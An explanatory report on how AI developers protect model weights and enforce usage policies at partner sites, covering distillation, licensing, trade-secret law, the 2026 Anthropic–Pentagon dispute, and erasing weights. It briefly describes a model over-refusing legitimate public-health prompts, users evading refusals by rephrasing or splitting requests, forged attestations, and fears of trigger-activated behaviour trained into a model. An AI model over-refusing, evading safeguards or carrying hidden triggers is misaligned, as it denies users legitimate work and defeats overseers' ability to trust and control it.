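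Distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, works better with the larger model's word probabilities as well as its text. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" 92 percent and "Sydney" 5 percent. Someone with the weights can read all the probabilities and train the smaller model to match them, which teaches it more per question than the answer alone. An approved program that returns only text withholds the probabilities but doesn't prevent distillation.

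At least one of the cloud companies the FTC studied could obtain its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The company wrote that the data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of good training data. The published passages do not show whether the contract allowed this. A developer that objects to distillation by its partner has to prohibit it in the contract, because the partner's requests may look like ordinary ones.

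When a licence ends, the partner may hold the original weights, versions it has retrained, and smaller models it has distilled. A contract can require the partner to delete all of these or let it keep some. If Microsoft has retrained an OpenAI model for Copilot, the published terms don't settle whether it may still use the result in 2033. A lease on the key could stop the original model from running when the licence ends, but it wouldn't affect a distilled model, which has its own weights and needs no key from the developer.

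An audit clause lets the developer check whether the partner is following the contract. Software companies have long used such clauses to count installations, often by sending accountants to examine a customer's records. This finds recorded copies, but an auditor is unlikely to find a secret copy on an unlisted disk. For model weights, a developer would want access to the key broker's logs and the software that runs the model, and perhaps to the machines themselves.

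### If one of the companies goes bankrupt

In the United States, a bankrupt company can usually "reject" a contract, meaning it stops performing its side and leaves the other party with a claim for damages. Rejection could badly harm a partner that had built its products on the bankrupt developer's model. Since 1988, however, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code has let licensees of intellectual property, including trade secrets, keep their existing rights for the rest of the term if they continue paying royalties.

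But the law preserves only the rights the partner already had. It doesn't oblige a bankrupt developer to train new versions or fix faults, or give a partner a right to the weights that its contract didn't include. If the developer's staff had left and nobody was running the key broker, a partner with encrypted weights could hold a valid licence but be unable to start the model. A careful partner might therefore ask the developer to place the key in escrow with a neutral third party, which would release it only if the developer failed. The developer would then have another key store to protect.

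Microsoft seems well prepared to continue without OpenAI. The FTC quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in 2023 that "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow", Microsoft would have all the rights it needed to continue the work, as well as the people, computing power and data. The remark predates both recent agreements, and if the October limits still apply, Microsoft's rights to the research methods could now end well before its rights to the models.

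A host or hardware owner can also become insolvent or take its machines back. In an insolvency, creditors might sell servers with a model's weights still on their drives. The creditors would not own the weights, but the developer might have to wait for a court before it could collect them. Ownership can also be complicated, as when an Anthropic subsidiary, according to Rijo, leases equipment from Broadcom, which accepts notes in place of rent. Encryption helps the developer in all these cases, because whoever ends up with the drives can't read the weights as long as the key was not stored there too.

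### Encryption against a partner with rights

Confidential computing gives the developer less protection once a partner has a licence. The developer has to release the key to the partner's approved programs, and a partner with broad rights can insist that these include its own research tools. The developer can then use attestation to verify which of the partner's programs has the weights, but attestation does not stop that program from copying them. The partner may also have readable copies from before the encryption began, and a key broker cannot revoke access to those.

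This argument is convincing, at least for Microsoft itself. The company appears to have rights to the weights and code, and some freedom to build on both. It has also hosted OpenAI's models for years, and OpenAI could not take back the knowledge Microsoft has already gained.

The argument is much weaker when the partner only has a right to run the model. Suppose a cloud company may use a model in its own products until the end of 2032 but may not retrain it. The developer can register the company's servers with the broker, approve only the program that answers requests, and let the last lease expire on 31 December 2032. If a team at the company tries to load the weights into a training program, that program's fingerprint doesn't match the approved one, so the broker doesn't release the key. The developer also gets a record of when the attempt was made and on which chip.

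The team could get around the refusal by forging an attestation, as TEE.fail did, but it could then hardly claim to have misread the contract. Companies can argue for years about whether "use in our services" includes retraining a model. Soldering a device to a memory module is much harder to explain to a judge. Even if the encryption is imperfect, bypassing it can create plain evidence of bad faith in what would otherwise be a dispute over the meaning of a clause.

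Encryption also lets a company use a model without letting every employee copy it. Mistral's leaked model came from an employee of a customer that was allowed to have it, but the employee had no right to publish it. Most people at Microsoft or Amazon have no reason to access the weights, and their employers should want to prevent them from doing so. Even a partner with the broadest possible licence benefits from a system in which no single engineer can copy the weights.

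None of this works unless the developer controls the broker and the list of approved programs. On Bedrock, AWS signs the attestations, so a record of AWS's conduct could come from AWS itself.

Detecting a breach is also of little use if the developer can't afford to act on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036. If Anthropic caught Amazon exceeding its rights, it could hardly withdraw Claude immediately. It would more likely negotiate, and a clear record of the breach would strengthen its position.

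### What trade-secret law adds

A contract binds only the companies that signed it, so if an employee of the host sells the weights to a competitor, the developer needs another ground for suing the competitor. Copyright may not work, because courts have not settled whether it protects numbers that a machine produced in training. Trade-secret law fits better, since it can protect almost any valuable information that a company keeps secret.

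Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 directive has a similar test. An owner who discloses the secret to people with no duty of confidence can lose the protection altogether. If a developer gave 200 customers readable weights under loosely worded contracts, a thief would have the obvious defence that the weights were not secret.

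Sharing a trade secret with partners does not by itself end its legal protection. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given outside suppliers drawings of parts under confidentiality agreements, and had not always got them back. A US appeals court let the maker's claim proceed, reasoning that perfect security would cost too much and that a jury should weigh the cost of each further precaution against its benefit.

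Another American court took a similar view of physical spying in *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970). Photographers had flown over an unfinished, still-roofless chemical plant to record a secret process. The court held that du Pont did not have to build a temporary roof to keep its trade secret protection.

Both decisions help a developer that uses confidential computing, because it must prove only that its precautions were reasonable for what it was protecting, not that the encryption was unbreakable. What is reasonable depends on the value of the secret and the known risks. Now that researchers have published cheap memory-bus attacks, a court might expect a developer with billions of dollars at stake to add guards, registered chips or a sealed case, especially in a building the customer controls.

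Distillation is harder to fit into trade secret law. Taking apart an honestly obtained product to learn how it works is generally legal, and querying a model is similar. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court ruled that using a bot to copy a large part of a database of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up the individual quotes. Developers would be safer writing a ban on distillation into the contract than relying on either analogy.

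A developer that wins in court can recover its losses and the thief's profits, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, an American court can add as much as twice that amount. The threat of such a judgment deters Amazon or a bank far more than a leaker who could never pay it.

Money also doesn't make the weights secret again. A court can order the thief to delete its copies and can sometimes send officers to seize them, but the order does not apply to strangers the court cannot identify. People who downloaded the file without reason to know it was stolen may not have broken this law. Once enough people have a copy, the information is no longer secret, so the law no longer protects it.

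In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, the association that licensed the encryption for DVDs sued about two months after a program that decrypted films appeared online in October 1999. In January 2000 it obtained an order against publishing the program. A California appeals court reversed that order in 2004 because the program had probably spread so widely by January 2000 that there was no secret left to protect.

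## Enforcing usage rules where the developer cannot see: the Pentagon dispute over Claude

Developers attach an acceptable-use policy to their models, which a customer can break without copying anything. A developer that runs the model itself can watch for violations, but it may never learn of them when someone else runs the machine. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court after disagreeing about two such rules. The case produced sworn statements about what Anthropic could see and do once Claude was running on classified systems.

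### Two forbidden uses

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

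In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also objected that surveillance law had not been written with AI's ability to analyse bulk data in mind, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

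Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides were mainly arguing about who decides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

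Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which bars a supplier from defence work. Congress created this power to deal with sabotage by hostile actors. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), when Congress passed one of the two laws Hegseth used, the examples before it were the Russian company Kaspersky and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That same day the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

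### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because claims under one of the laws must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Lawfare. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for suspecting sabotage.

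The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its work, even though Lin found the parallel designation unlawful.

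On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

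### What Anthropic swore it could not do

Michael set out the Pentagon's original reasoning in a four-page memorandum. He warned of "backdoors" and said Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government repeated the point in its first court filing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, responded in a sworn declaration that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after deployment, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. He said the model does not change by itself. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone may use it.

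Ramasamy stated that the usage policy is purely a contract. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. According to a statement quoted in Anthropic's brief, the company also cannot operate or read any monitoring software that runs alongside the model. Anthropic can influence the military's use of Claude only before deployment.

There are good reasons to believe this, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying it. Anthropic made the statements under oath, and the opposing side had access to the systems. The Pentagon said it was auditing its Anthropic software for intrusions, and its lawyers never claimed to have found one. By the summer they had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Lin treated the point as undisputed.

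The declaration describes Anthropic's access, not its partners'. The company that runs the platform hosting Claude Gov may be able to do more than Anthropic can, unless it has also shut out its own staff, as Amazon says it does with zero operator access.

Michael made two further accusations that show how little Anthropic could do to enforce its rules. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving operations. Even on Michael's account, nothing technical would have stopped a commander who skipped the call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. A developer that cannot see how customers use its model has to ask, but the Pentagon treated the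 question as a sign of hostility. Michael listed the episode among the reasons for the designation even after Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

### The fear about the next model

At the hearing in May, Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to forget about a real-time kill switch. He said the model was still unpredictable and the Pentagon would soon need a newer one, which might be totally different, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was highly critical of Hegseth's decision and later dissented.

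Katsas had a point, because Anthropic's evidence about remote access doesn't cover what the company might train into its next model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every model on the intended tasks and then decides whether to install it. Such tests should catch a model that refuses ordinary military work. They are less likely to catch behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, because testers would have to guess the trigger.

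But the government conceded that this would be true of any supplier's model, and its lawyer told the Washington court that the main issue was trust. The evidence that Anthropic would plant such behaviour was thin, and a company planning sabotage would have little reason to argue openly for months about contract terms. Lin's ruling is more convincing on the facts about Anthropic, but Katsas identified the real technical gap, which is that a customer can cut the developer off from a running model but still has to trust how the developer trained it.

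### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, but published limits close to Anthropic's, against using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. To avoid relying on the contract alone, OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, never on a device in the field such as a drone. It also said it would run and update its own safety systems and involve employees with security clearances.

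If this works as OpenAI describes, the company has more technical control over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic ever had. Safety software that OpenAI runs could block a request during an operation. The Pentagon thus accepted OpenAI having close to the same power it had accused Anthropic of holding. However, OpenAI gave up the contractual right to forbid uses that the law allows.

Critics objected that OpenAI's limits relied on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change or reinterpret. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the law as it stood at signing, and it soon added a more explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, which the government later submitted to the court in California, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about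 them was lies. He apologised for the tone a few days later in a statement published by Anthropic, adding that OpenAI itself had called the announcement of its deal confusing.

Ramasamy's declaration supports OpenAI's view that wording is not enough, since Anthropic had strict wording and no way to enforce it. Cloud-only deployment keeps the model off a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre can still choose a target and send the coordinates over a network. OpenAI's public description does not specify how much the cleared employees may read, or whether they may stop a use they consider forbidden.

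Google's classified terms are known only from the press. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google would also help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. As reported, the clause on surveillance and weapons states an intention that Google could hardly enforce, and the duty to adjust the filters weakens the one safeguard that doesn't depend on the Pentagon's good faith. Many Google employees had urged the company to refuse classified work. Google answered that supplying its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

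For unclassified work, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails for government users, according to Built In. "All" is probably too strong, because a supplier can switch off a filter, but refusals trained into the weights remain until it trains a different version.

### Which tools work on a customer's site

On its own service, a developer can enforce its policy through software that can also be shipped with the model, and through employees who can see how the model is being used.

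| Tool | On the developer's service | On a site the customer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Work | Work, unless the customer can retrain the model |
| Classifiers | Block requests and alert the developer | Can block requests, but the alert may reach nobody outside |
| Account bans | Developer closes one account | Developer can at most cut off the whole site |
| Logs | Developer can search them | Customer keeps them |
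| Rate limits | Apply to each account | Apply to the machine |

A developer trains a model to decline certain requests by rewarding it for doing so on many examples. This behavior is stored in the weights, so it works without a network or a separate program. However, the model also refuses some honest users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases resemble those of someone planning an attack. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

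A determined user can often get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. A hundred failed attempts might draw attention on the developer's service, but the developer cannot see them on a private server, so the user can keep trying. A phrasing that works once will keep working until the developer supplies a new model.

A classifier is a smaller model that reads prompts and answers and estimates how likely they are to break a rule. On Anthropic's commercial service, it can intervene in real time. Claude Gov has only a limited version that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. A developer could insist on a classifier that blocks, but it would go out of date at an isolated site as users found new ways past it.

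**Account bans.** The customer's administrators decide who may log in, and the developer may not know the users' names. If the developer discovered that one analyst was misusing the model, it would have to ask the customer to act. Its only direct sanction would be to withhold the model key at the next renewal, which would stop the model for all of the customer's users.

That sanction is also the kind of kill switch the Pentagon feared. Anthropic's best argument in court was that it had no means of shutting Claude down. A developer that protected its weights with a 30-day lease, or with a heartbeat like the one on Google's connected servers, could not have sworn to that. Leases reduce the developer's risk from a stolen or disputed server, but they also let the developer cut off a customer that needs the model in a war. A developer selling to armies may have to choose between having that protection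 and being able to assure customers that it cannot shut the model down.

Software inside the confidential virtual machine could log every request in an encrypted, numbered chain, so that a missing entry would leave a visible gap. The log would preserve evidence for a later investigation, but the customer holds the disks and can refuse to hand them over. Someone would also need a reason to start an investigation.

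**Rate limits.** A cap on tokens per hour works without anyone reading prompts or outputs, and the customer cannot remove it without changing the approved program. Per-user limits are less reliable because the customer controls the user list and can create more accounts. A cap on the whole machine is harder to evade, but a customer that has paid for eight GPUs and wants to use them fully will not welcome it.

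### What attestation can prove about use

A developer can include a classifier in the measured software and route every answer through it. If the customer removes or replaces the classifier, or lowers its threshold, the fingerprint changes and the key broker does not release the key. The measurement can also cover the model's weights and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Measuring the weights would reveal whether the customer had retrained the model to refuse less. Unless the customer used one of the hardware attacks described earlier, the developer would know that its safeguards were running, even at a site it could not visit.

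A classifier cannot always determine from a request what the customer is doing. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations, with numbers in place of names, and asks which phones were present at all three meetings on a list. The phones might belong to members of a militia abroad or to people who attended protests in Chicago. If the coordinates are also coded, the two requests can be identical, and no classifier can tell them apart. The analyst can state a purpose, but the classifier has no way to check it.

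The ban on autonomous weapons has the same problem, but with the model's output. Suppose a program asks the model to rank vehicles in a drone image by how likely they are to carry weapons. An officer might study the ranking for an hour, or another program might pass the top result to a missile. Either would happen after the answer has left the protected area, so attestation doesn't cover it.

A developer could extend the protected area to include the next step, for example by approving only an application that shows each recommendation to a person and waits for a signed confirmation before releasing it. Attestation would then show that someone had pressed a button, but not whether that person had looked at the image or was confirming two hundred targets an hour because a superior had demanded it. The customer could also photograph the screen and type the result into another system.

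Attestation therefore works best for rules about the text itself, such as a ban on instructions for making nerve agents. Both of Anthropic's disputed rules concern whose data goes into the model and how its answers are used, so even perfect software could not have enforced them fully.

### Noticing misuse from counts alone

When neither the operator nor the developer may see content, the software can still report totals. Whether totals reveal misuse depends on how common the misuse is. A site might handle a million requests a day, ten of which break a serious rule. If a classifier catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent requests, it would flag about 1,009 requests a day, of which about 1,000 would be false alarms.

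The number of false alarms would also vary by about 30 from day to day by chance, so nobody looking at the total would notice if the misuse stopped or doubled. On its own service, a developer has people or a stronger model read the flagged conversations. Without that step, the developer can learn almost nothing about rare abuse, even from a classifier that performs well by ordinary standards. The classifier can still block the nine requests it catches, but it would also refuse a thousand innocent ones.

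Large programmes are easier to notice. Surveillance of millions of people would require many requests, and if the data contained recognisable American names and addresses, the count for that category might rise tenfold. A customer who expected requests to be counted could remove the names and addresses first.

### Copying the model through its answers

Copying a model by distillation also takes many requests. Developers try to catch it on their own services by looking for accounts that send unusual numbers of requests, ask similar series of questions or share payment details. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies trying to copy Claude's abilities.

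A customer with its own server doesn't need fraudulent accounts. If each of those 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 16 billion tokens. A server producing an assumed 5,000 tokens a second would generate 432 million a day and finish in 37 days. The customer could also spread the work over a year, running it at night when the server is less busy.

A token count gives some warning that a customer is copying the model, and Google's connected servers already report one. But a bank summarising ten million old contracts would produce a similar total for a legitimate reason. The variety of the requests is a better clue. The contracts all resemble each other, whereas someone copying a general-purpose model needs examples of programming, mathematics, translation and many other subjects. Software in the protected area could measure this variety and report only that figure. The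 test would miss a customer copying the model for one task, such as reading contracts, though that customer would also take less of the model's value.

The developer can also make each answer less useful for training a copy. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and that written reasoning is especially valuable training material. The approved program can withhold it, along with the word probabilities, and attestation can confirm that it does. The program can also slightly bias the model's choice of words in a secret statistical pattern. A copy trained on enough answers tends to pick up traces of the pattern, which the developer could look for if the copy ever appeared in public, but not if it stayed inside a ministry.

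### Signed summaries and auditors on site

One proposal is for the protected software to produce a signed monthly summary. It might give the number of requests, the number the classifier blocked, the number of flags in each agreed category, and the software version running. The signature would stop the customer from altering the figures, and consecutive numbering would reveal a missing month. The developer could make the next lease depend on receiving the summary. At an air-gapped site, a security officer would read the summary before letting a courier carry it out.

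Even totals alone can reveal secrets. From a sudden rise in requests involving Persian text, an outsider might infer that an operation against Iran was near. The software could round the figures, add random noise or delay the report by several months. Each of these would protect the customer but make the summary less informative for the developer, which has little information to spare according to the arithmetic above.

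An on-site auditor could read the flagged conversations and check where the answers went. This is the only proposal that addresses both the false alarms and whether the stated purpose is true. With a security clearance, the auditor could ask to see the source of the phone data or sit in the room where officers confirm targets. OpenAI's cleared employees might do something similar, if their role extends that far.

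It is hard to decide who should employ the auditor. The developer's employee has a reason to report violations, but the customer has to trust that person with its secrets. The customer's own inspector needs no new access but is less likely to report violations by their employer. An outside firm chosen by both sides would be a compromise, as in financial auditing, although the customer would still control what the firm saw. In any of these arrangements, the auditor could tell the developer whether the customer had kept to the agreed uses without describing the uses themselves.

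### The customer's reasons to refuse

A military customer has strong reasons to refuse such checks. A classifier that wrongly blocks one request in a thousand could get people killed in battle, even if the same error rate would only be a nuisance in an office. Classified information is restricted to people who need it for their work, and enforcing a supplier's policy would be an unusual reason to share it. The government also answers to courts, Congress and voters, unlike Anthropic's managers. Responding to Lin's decision, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

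The same case applies to companies in a milder form. A law firm or hospital that moved the model into its own building to keep its files private would gain little if the developer's auditor then read the most sensitive ones. Anthropic's June 2026 change to its log-keeping had already made several large customers wary of privacy exceptions.

These arguments are strongest against a supplier that can interrupt an operation and much weaker against a review months afterwards. Courts and Congress also have trouble overseeing secret programmes they don't know about, and Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. But whether or not its arguments hold up, a customer that holds the machine can refuse the auditor and buy from a supplier that asks for less, as Hegseth told Amodei the Pentagon would.

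The developer can also stop supplying the customer. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it would help it move to another supplier if the two could not agree. Even a model that the developer cannot switch off falls behind newer ones within months, so a customer that wants the latest version has to maintain a good relationship with the developer. This gives the developer some influence over a site it cannot see, but only if it learns of the misuse, perhaps from a journalist or a whistleblower, and if its competitors would not sell the customer something just as good.

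## Withdrawing a model and checking that it is gone

When a customer stops using a model, the weights stay on the machines until somebody erases them. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude from its systems because it no longer wanted to depend on Anthropic, so its orders dealt mainly with use of the model. A developer in Anthropic's position would also want to know that nobody had kept a copy of the weights, which is much harder to establish than that use has stopped.

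### The order to remove Claude

On 27 February, Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch suppliers, during which Anthropic had to keep providing Claude. In early March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued instructions for the switch. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Davies gave military organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and from the department's technology purchasing lists.

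CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. The applicant also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Its research laboratory then told contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

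Contractors had to certify that they had complied. Pentagon contracting officers had 30 days to notify them, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The large contractors passed the order on to their suppliers. The drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers in *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) to read the memo, take "appropriate measures" and expect questions about compliance.

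There was no standard certificate. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, describes requests that differed even between offices of the same agency. One form had a box for companies that used Anthropic's products and another for companies that did not, both worded so poorly that a contractor could arguably tick either. Other forms asked whether any subcontractor used Claude or any delivered product relied on it. Many cited the False Statements Act, which makes lying to the federal government a crime.

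An honest contractor could still get the answer wrong, because a program it buys may send text to Claude in the background. Breaking Defense notes that the user may have no obvious way to tell. The certificates also depended on each company's own inquiries.

### What the courts changed and what the Pentagon did

In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred federal agencies from enforcing Trump's order. The injunction took effect on 2 April, and the next day the agency that buys technology for much of the government restored Claude, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

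The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, though, and the removal continued. Davies's second memo, issued the day the injunction took effect, was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) reports that the government listed a Pentagon memo of that date, apparently the same one, among its steps to obey the court. The designation under the other law stayed in force because the Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The courts brought Claude back for civilian agencies but did little to slow its removal from the military.

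On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that Maven, the Palantir system for analysing intelligence, had switched months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which relays the BBC's story, this was about two months later than planned because several systems contained Claude. (The original deadline was less than six weeks before the report.)

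Michael's 90 percent figure measures how much work had moved to another model, not how many copies of Claude had been destroyed. Public accounts of the removal do not cover what happened to the files containing Claude's weights, who held the keys to them, or whether anyone checked the drives. A contractor could truthfully certify that it did not use Claude while still keeping Claude's files on an unplugged drive.

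Anthropic could not have checked for itself whether its models were gone, because it had no access to them after delivery. Its partners may also have had good reasons to keep copies, since other agencies still used Claude. According to press reports cited by the court, even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

### Stopping, erasing and accounting for copies

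Withdrawing a model can involve stopping new requests, stopping the running copy, destroying stored copies, and showing that no other copy exists. In February and March, most civilian agencies needed only to stop requests. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. These blocks were enough where the model ran in a supplier's cloud, because the agency had no weights to erase.

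On a customer's own server, each available step does only part of the job:

| Step | New requests | Running copy | Stored copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the lease lapse | Stops them at expiry | Stops it, if the software clears the key and weights | Leaves encrypted files |
| Cutting the power | Stops them until a restart | Stops it, and memory soon fades | Leaves them on the drives |
| Cryptographic erasure | Does not stop them while the model is loaded | Leaves it running | Makes them unreadable, if every copy of the key is gone |
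| Overwriting | Stops them if it covers the memory in use | Erases it if it covers that memory | Erases what the overwriting program can reach |
| Returning the machine | Stops them at that site | Stops it once unplugged | Moves the drives out of the customer's hands |

None of these steps shows that no other copy exists. They also depend on each other. If a developer lets a lease lapse but leaves the key in an on-site key store, the model stops running only until someone gets the key released again.

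Returning the machine gives the developer the most direct evidence that the model is gone, because its staff can check the drives' serial numbers against the original list and then destroy the drives. A military customer will rarely agree to this, since the same drives may hold classified prompts. The US National Security Agency's rules require classified solid-state drives to be ground into particles no larger than 2 millimetres. The customer would do the grinding itself, and the developer would have to accept a certificate that the customer had destroyed the right drives.

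### What stays in memory

Memory chips keep their data briefly after losing power. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman and colleagues found that data in ordinary memory chips usually faded within seconds at room temperature. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C, less than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. A quick restart may therefore leave readable data behind, but several minutes unplugged at normal temperature should clear the memory.

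This matters more for GPUs than for the main processor, because Hopper and Blackwell GPUs hold the weights in readable form. A thief could not easily remove the memory chips from the GPU's package, but might try to restart the server with different software before the data faded. NVIDIA designed its confidential mode to clear the GPU's memory before another program can use it, so the thief would also have to prevent that clearing.

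Without such clearing, one program can read what another left behind. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf showed this on GPUs from AMD, Apple and others, but found no leak on the NVIDIA devices they tested. On one AMD card, their program recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the victim's program used the GPU, which added up to about 181 megabytes per answer from a small language model. They used this data to reconstruct another user's conversation. The flaw was in a small working area of the chip, so it would not by itself yield a terabyte of weights, but it shows why a host should clear a GPU before reassigning it.

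Software also copies memory to drives on purpose when it writes a crash report, a hibernation file or a saved image of a virtual machine, and any of these can contain the model key. The TEE encrypts whatever the host saves from outside, but software inside the confidential virtual machine could write a readable crash report, so the developer has to turn off crash reports there before installation.

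### NIST's conditions for erasing a key

The usual American standard for erasing drives is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version, from September 2025, keeps the earlier version's three levels of sanitization. "Clear" protects against simple recovery with ordinary software. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory. "Destroy" does the same and also leaves the drive unusable. NIST now refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for the exact commands for each kind of drive.

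Overwriting works well on magnetic disks but less well on the solid-state drives in AI servers. A solid-state drive has more memory cells than it reports and constantly moves data among them to spread the wear. When a program overwrites a file, the drive may put the new data in fresh cells and leave the old data in place. *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei et al., 2011) checked this by taking drives apart. Overwriting the whole visible drive twice usually worked, but not always, and one drive reported a successful erasure while its data remained intact.

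Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem by destroying the key, which takes a fraction of a second, and leaving the encrypted data in place. NIST accepts it as a form of purging only if the data were encrypted before they were written to the drive, the encryption is strong, and the organisation can find and destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies in escrow. If a second key encrypts the data key, destroying the second key is enough, provided no unencrypted copy of the data key survives.

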